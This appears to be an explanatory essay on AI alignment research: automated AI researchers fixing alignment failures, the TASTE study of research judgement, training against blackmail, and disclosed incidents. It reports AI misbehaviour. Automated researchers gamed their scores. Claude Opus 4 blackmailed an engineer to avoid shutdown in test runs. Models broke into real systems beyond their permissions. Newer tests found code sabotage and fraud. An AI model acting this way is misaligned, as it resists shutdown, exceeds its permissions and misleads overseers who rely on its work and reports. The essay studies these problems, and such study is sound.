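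Five AI researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden tricks, such as training on the test questions. The researcher then trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score, shared what it learned with the others and tried again.

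The score combined three to five benchmarks. If a model scored s₀ on a benchmark before training and s afterwards, and a perfect score is 1, the method had closed this share of the gap:

c = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

The AI researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n), which meant they couldn't make up for neglecting one benchmark by doing very well on the others. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero.

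They made progress on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always worked in test conversations run by the auditing tool Petri. When they optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Using several different measures of the same thing therefore helps anyone who has to judge a system by proxies, because several are much harder to satisfy by accident than one.

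Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for each. The automated researchers beat the best human proposal for every failure, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for the human researchers.

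The comparison is lopsided, because the people submitted an idea and never saw a score, while the AI researchers made roughly 150 scored attempts at each failure. The best of 150 noisy scores is also partly due to luck. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat it as a direct comparison. The difference in cost is easier to interpret. An AI researcher uses about $4 an hour of computing for its own model, so five of them working for two days cost less than $1,000. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

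In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Claude Sonnet 5 raised the early version's alignment score on Petri to 65%, using about 2,400 training examples. The released model scored 72%. A weaker model can evidently correct a stronger one to a large extent, at least as Petri measures it. But Claude Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so that score isn't an independent measurement of the result.

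These experiments support the optimists' hope that AI will help people correct AI. Once somebody has turned a flaw into a good set of tests, fixing it may soon take days and cost very little. But Chen and colleagues list new or rare failures among the main problems for their approach, because without a benchmark the AI researchers have nothing to improve. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a model works for days at a time, because each attempted repair would take much longer to test. An AI researcher could probably spend an afternoon designing a bus timetable that served the hospital, but somebody would have to count the patients first.

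### What the repaired models lost

Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. They tested each repaired model on college-level knowledge, school mathematics and 200 prompts with precise instructions, and all ten winning methods passed. But all ten repaired models got worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points.

They passed because a drop of that size on 200 prompts could be chance, and a model failed the check only if it lost roughly 11 to 13 points. Together, the drops look less like chance. If a repair were equally likely to raise or lower the score, ten independent results would all be drops only once in 1,024 times. These results aren't fully independent, because the experiment used just five starting models and the same prompts throughout, but even five independent results would all be drops only once in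 32 times.

Chen and colleagues publish these figures openly and describe the check as a way to rule out a collapse. But someone who read only the pass marks would believe that the repairs had done no damage. The doctors who used the American hospital score had the same difficulty, because they saw one patient at a time. The three tests wouldn't reveal damage to any other ability.

The AI researchers also cheated sometimes. Chen and colleagues identified 39 cases among 1,601 methods. In 26 of them, an AI researcher reran the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a winning method. Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research, made the final decision about which suspected cases were real, so the true number may be higher.

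People may struggle to check such work. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026) describes three similar projects at Arcadia Impact, each of which produced about 200 sets of changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through the records often misunderstood what had happened. The scores that the models tried to raise also often failed to reflect what the task was meant to achieve.

### Choosing between research proposals

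Before anyone can repair a flaw that has no benchmark, someone has to decide which investigation is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can make that kind of judgement. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote AI safety research proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5.

Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Sometimes they disagreed about whether a technique would work, and sometimes one of them had misread the text. Baig and colleagues therefore had them discuss each disagreement in pairs and score the proposals again. Baig and colleagues kept only judgements that a researcher felt strongly about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. For the remaining 92 pairs, they estimate that another researcher would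 agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

Most models did about as well as guessing. The best, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, which isn't impressive with so few pairs. A model that guessed would score at least 60% about one time in 26, and the best of a dozen models guessing independently would do so more than a third of the time.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among those that scored near chance, although both were leading models on general tests of AI agents. This kind of judgement may therefore not improve automatically as a model's other abilities improve.

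These results call for some caution. Claude Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals that addressed different questions. When two proposals address the same question, models seem to give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. One commenter on *TASTE* calculated that the human judges had only about ten minutes for each proposal, noted that the model could not search the web, and doubted that either could form a considered opinion under those conditions.

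Nobody carried out the proposals to see which were better, so *TASTE* measures only whether models agree with experts, and experts can share a mistake. Any attempt to measure judgement about unmeasured flaws has this problem, because the only standard available is the opinion of people who may also be unable to see them.

Even so, in these two experiments, AI systems doing research overtook experienced people within a working day when they had a benchmark, while leading models without one could barely tell proposals that experts liked from ones they didn't. A laboratory that relied on AI to choose its safety research might therefore become very good at fixing the flaws it could already measure, but no better at looking for others.

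*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that if laboratories gradually hand safety research over to AI, people could become convinced that a badly misaligned model is safe, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work. Some research tasks are hard to supervise, so mistakes in them go unnoticed. The mistakes are also likely to resemble each other, because the AI systems doing the research share weights, training data and methods.

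Suppose a laboratory relies on three studies, each with a 10% chance of missing a serious flaw. If the studies are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if half of that 10% comes from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss it about 5% of the time, fifty times as often as the laboratory would expect if it assumed independence. Adding a fourth study by an AI with the same blind spot would hardly help. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* acknowledges that human researchers share biases too. People missed the hospital score's flaw for years, for example, while using the same measure of accuracy.

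### Teaching Claude to give advice

A laboratory that removes one bad behaviour still has to find out whether it has corrected the cause. Anthropic has studied this with a test, which it first described in 2025, that puts a model in a fictional office and gives it a reason to do something terrible, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. According to an extract from *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

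Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways of training older Claude models not to blackmail. The obvious method, training on many similar situations in which an AI system behaves well, reduced blackmail only from 22% to 15%, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3%.

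Training on material quite unlike the test also worked. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a person, rather than the AI system, could achieve something reasonable by breaking a rule or avoiding supervision. The model learned to give that person thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this material worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that imitated the test. Stories about AI systems that behave admirably also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave and why.

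Training a model directly on situations like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits, whereas training it to advise other people improved both. This is some of the best evidence that a repair can improve behaviour beyond the flaw that prompted it, because a model that had only memorised the right answers to the test would have gained little from the advice training. Kutasov and colleagues also found that better-aligned models kept their lead during later reinforcement learning, so the effect didn't wear off.

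By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. People with authority, access and a clear measure had succeeded in correcting the behavior the test measures. But the perfect scores also mean that the test can no longer distinguish a model that would never blackmail anyone from one that would do so only in situations the test doesn't include.

Newer tests have found other problems that a count of blackmail attempts would not have revealed. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four, all in advanced models acting on their own: sabotaging code, helping with fraud, mislabelling data and coaching whistleblowers.

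### Flaws that Anthropic had already described

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. The models had access to the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. A few days later the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 in a test of its own. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking because the tests were meant to show what they could do.

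In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month after the disclosure, Anthropic blamed poor security and two flaws in its models, which engaged in motivated reasoning and were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic mentions in parentheses that it had described both flaws in earlier system cards.

Anthropic had noticed these flaws and written about them publicly, but they were still there when the models reached the internet. It may have tried to remove them and only partly succeeded, or it may have judged them tolerable as long as the models stayed inside a test. In either case, Anthropic had the authority, the expertise and a written description of the problem, and the flaws remained. This weakens the pessimists' division between visible flaws that get fixed and invisible ones that accumulate, but it hardly supports the optimists, because some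 known flaws remain until they hurt somebody outside the company.

Lindsey offers a reason why such repairs are difficult. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He is describing what often happens, so his account is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, also from Anthropic. In that paper, Kutasov and colleagues compared several kinds of training and found some that carried over to situations unlike the training material. The blackmail experiments also fit Lindsey's description, since the most obvious kind of training carried over least.

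His team's work on causes should help laboratories tell the two apart before an accident reveals the difference. If researchers can find out why a model took a harmful action, they can ask whether the same cause would operate elsewhere, instead of adding another test for the action itself. This is the tracing step of correction, and laboratories are better equipped for it than almost anyone. They can put thousands of copies of a model into invented situations, then retrain it with one thing changed and test it again. The Dutch tax authority had no comparable way to check whether correcting how its officials handled childcare benefits would also make them fairer about housing.
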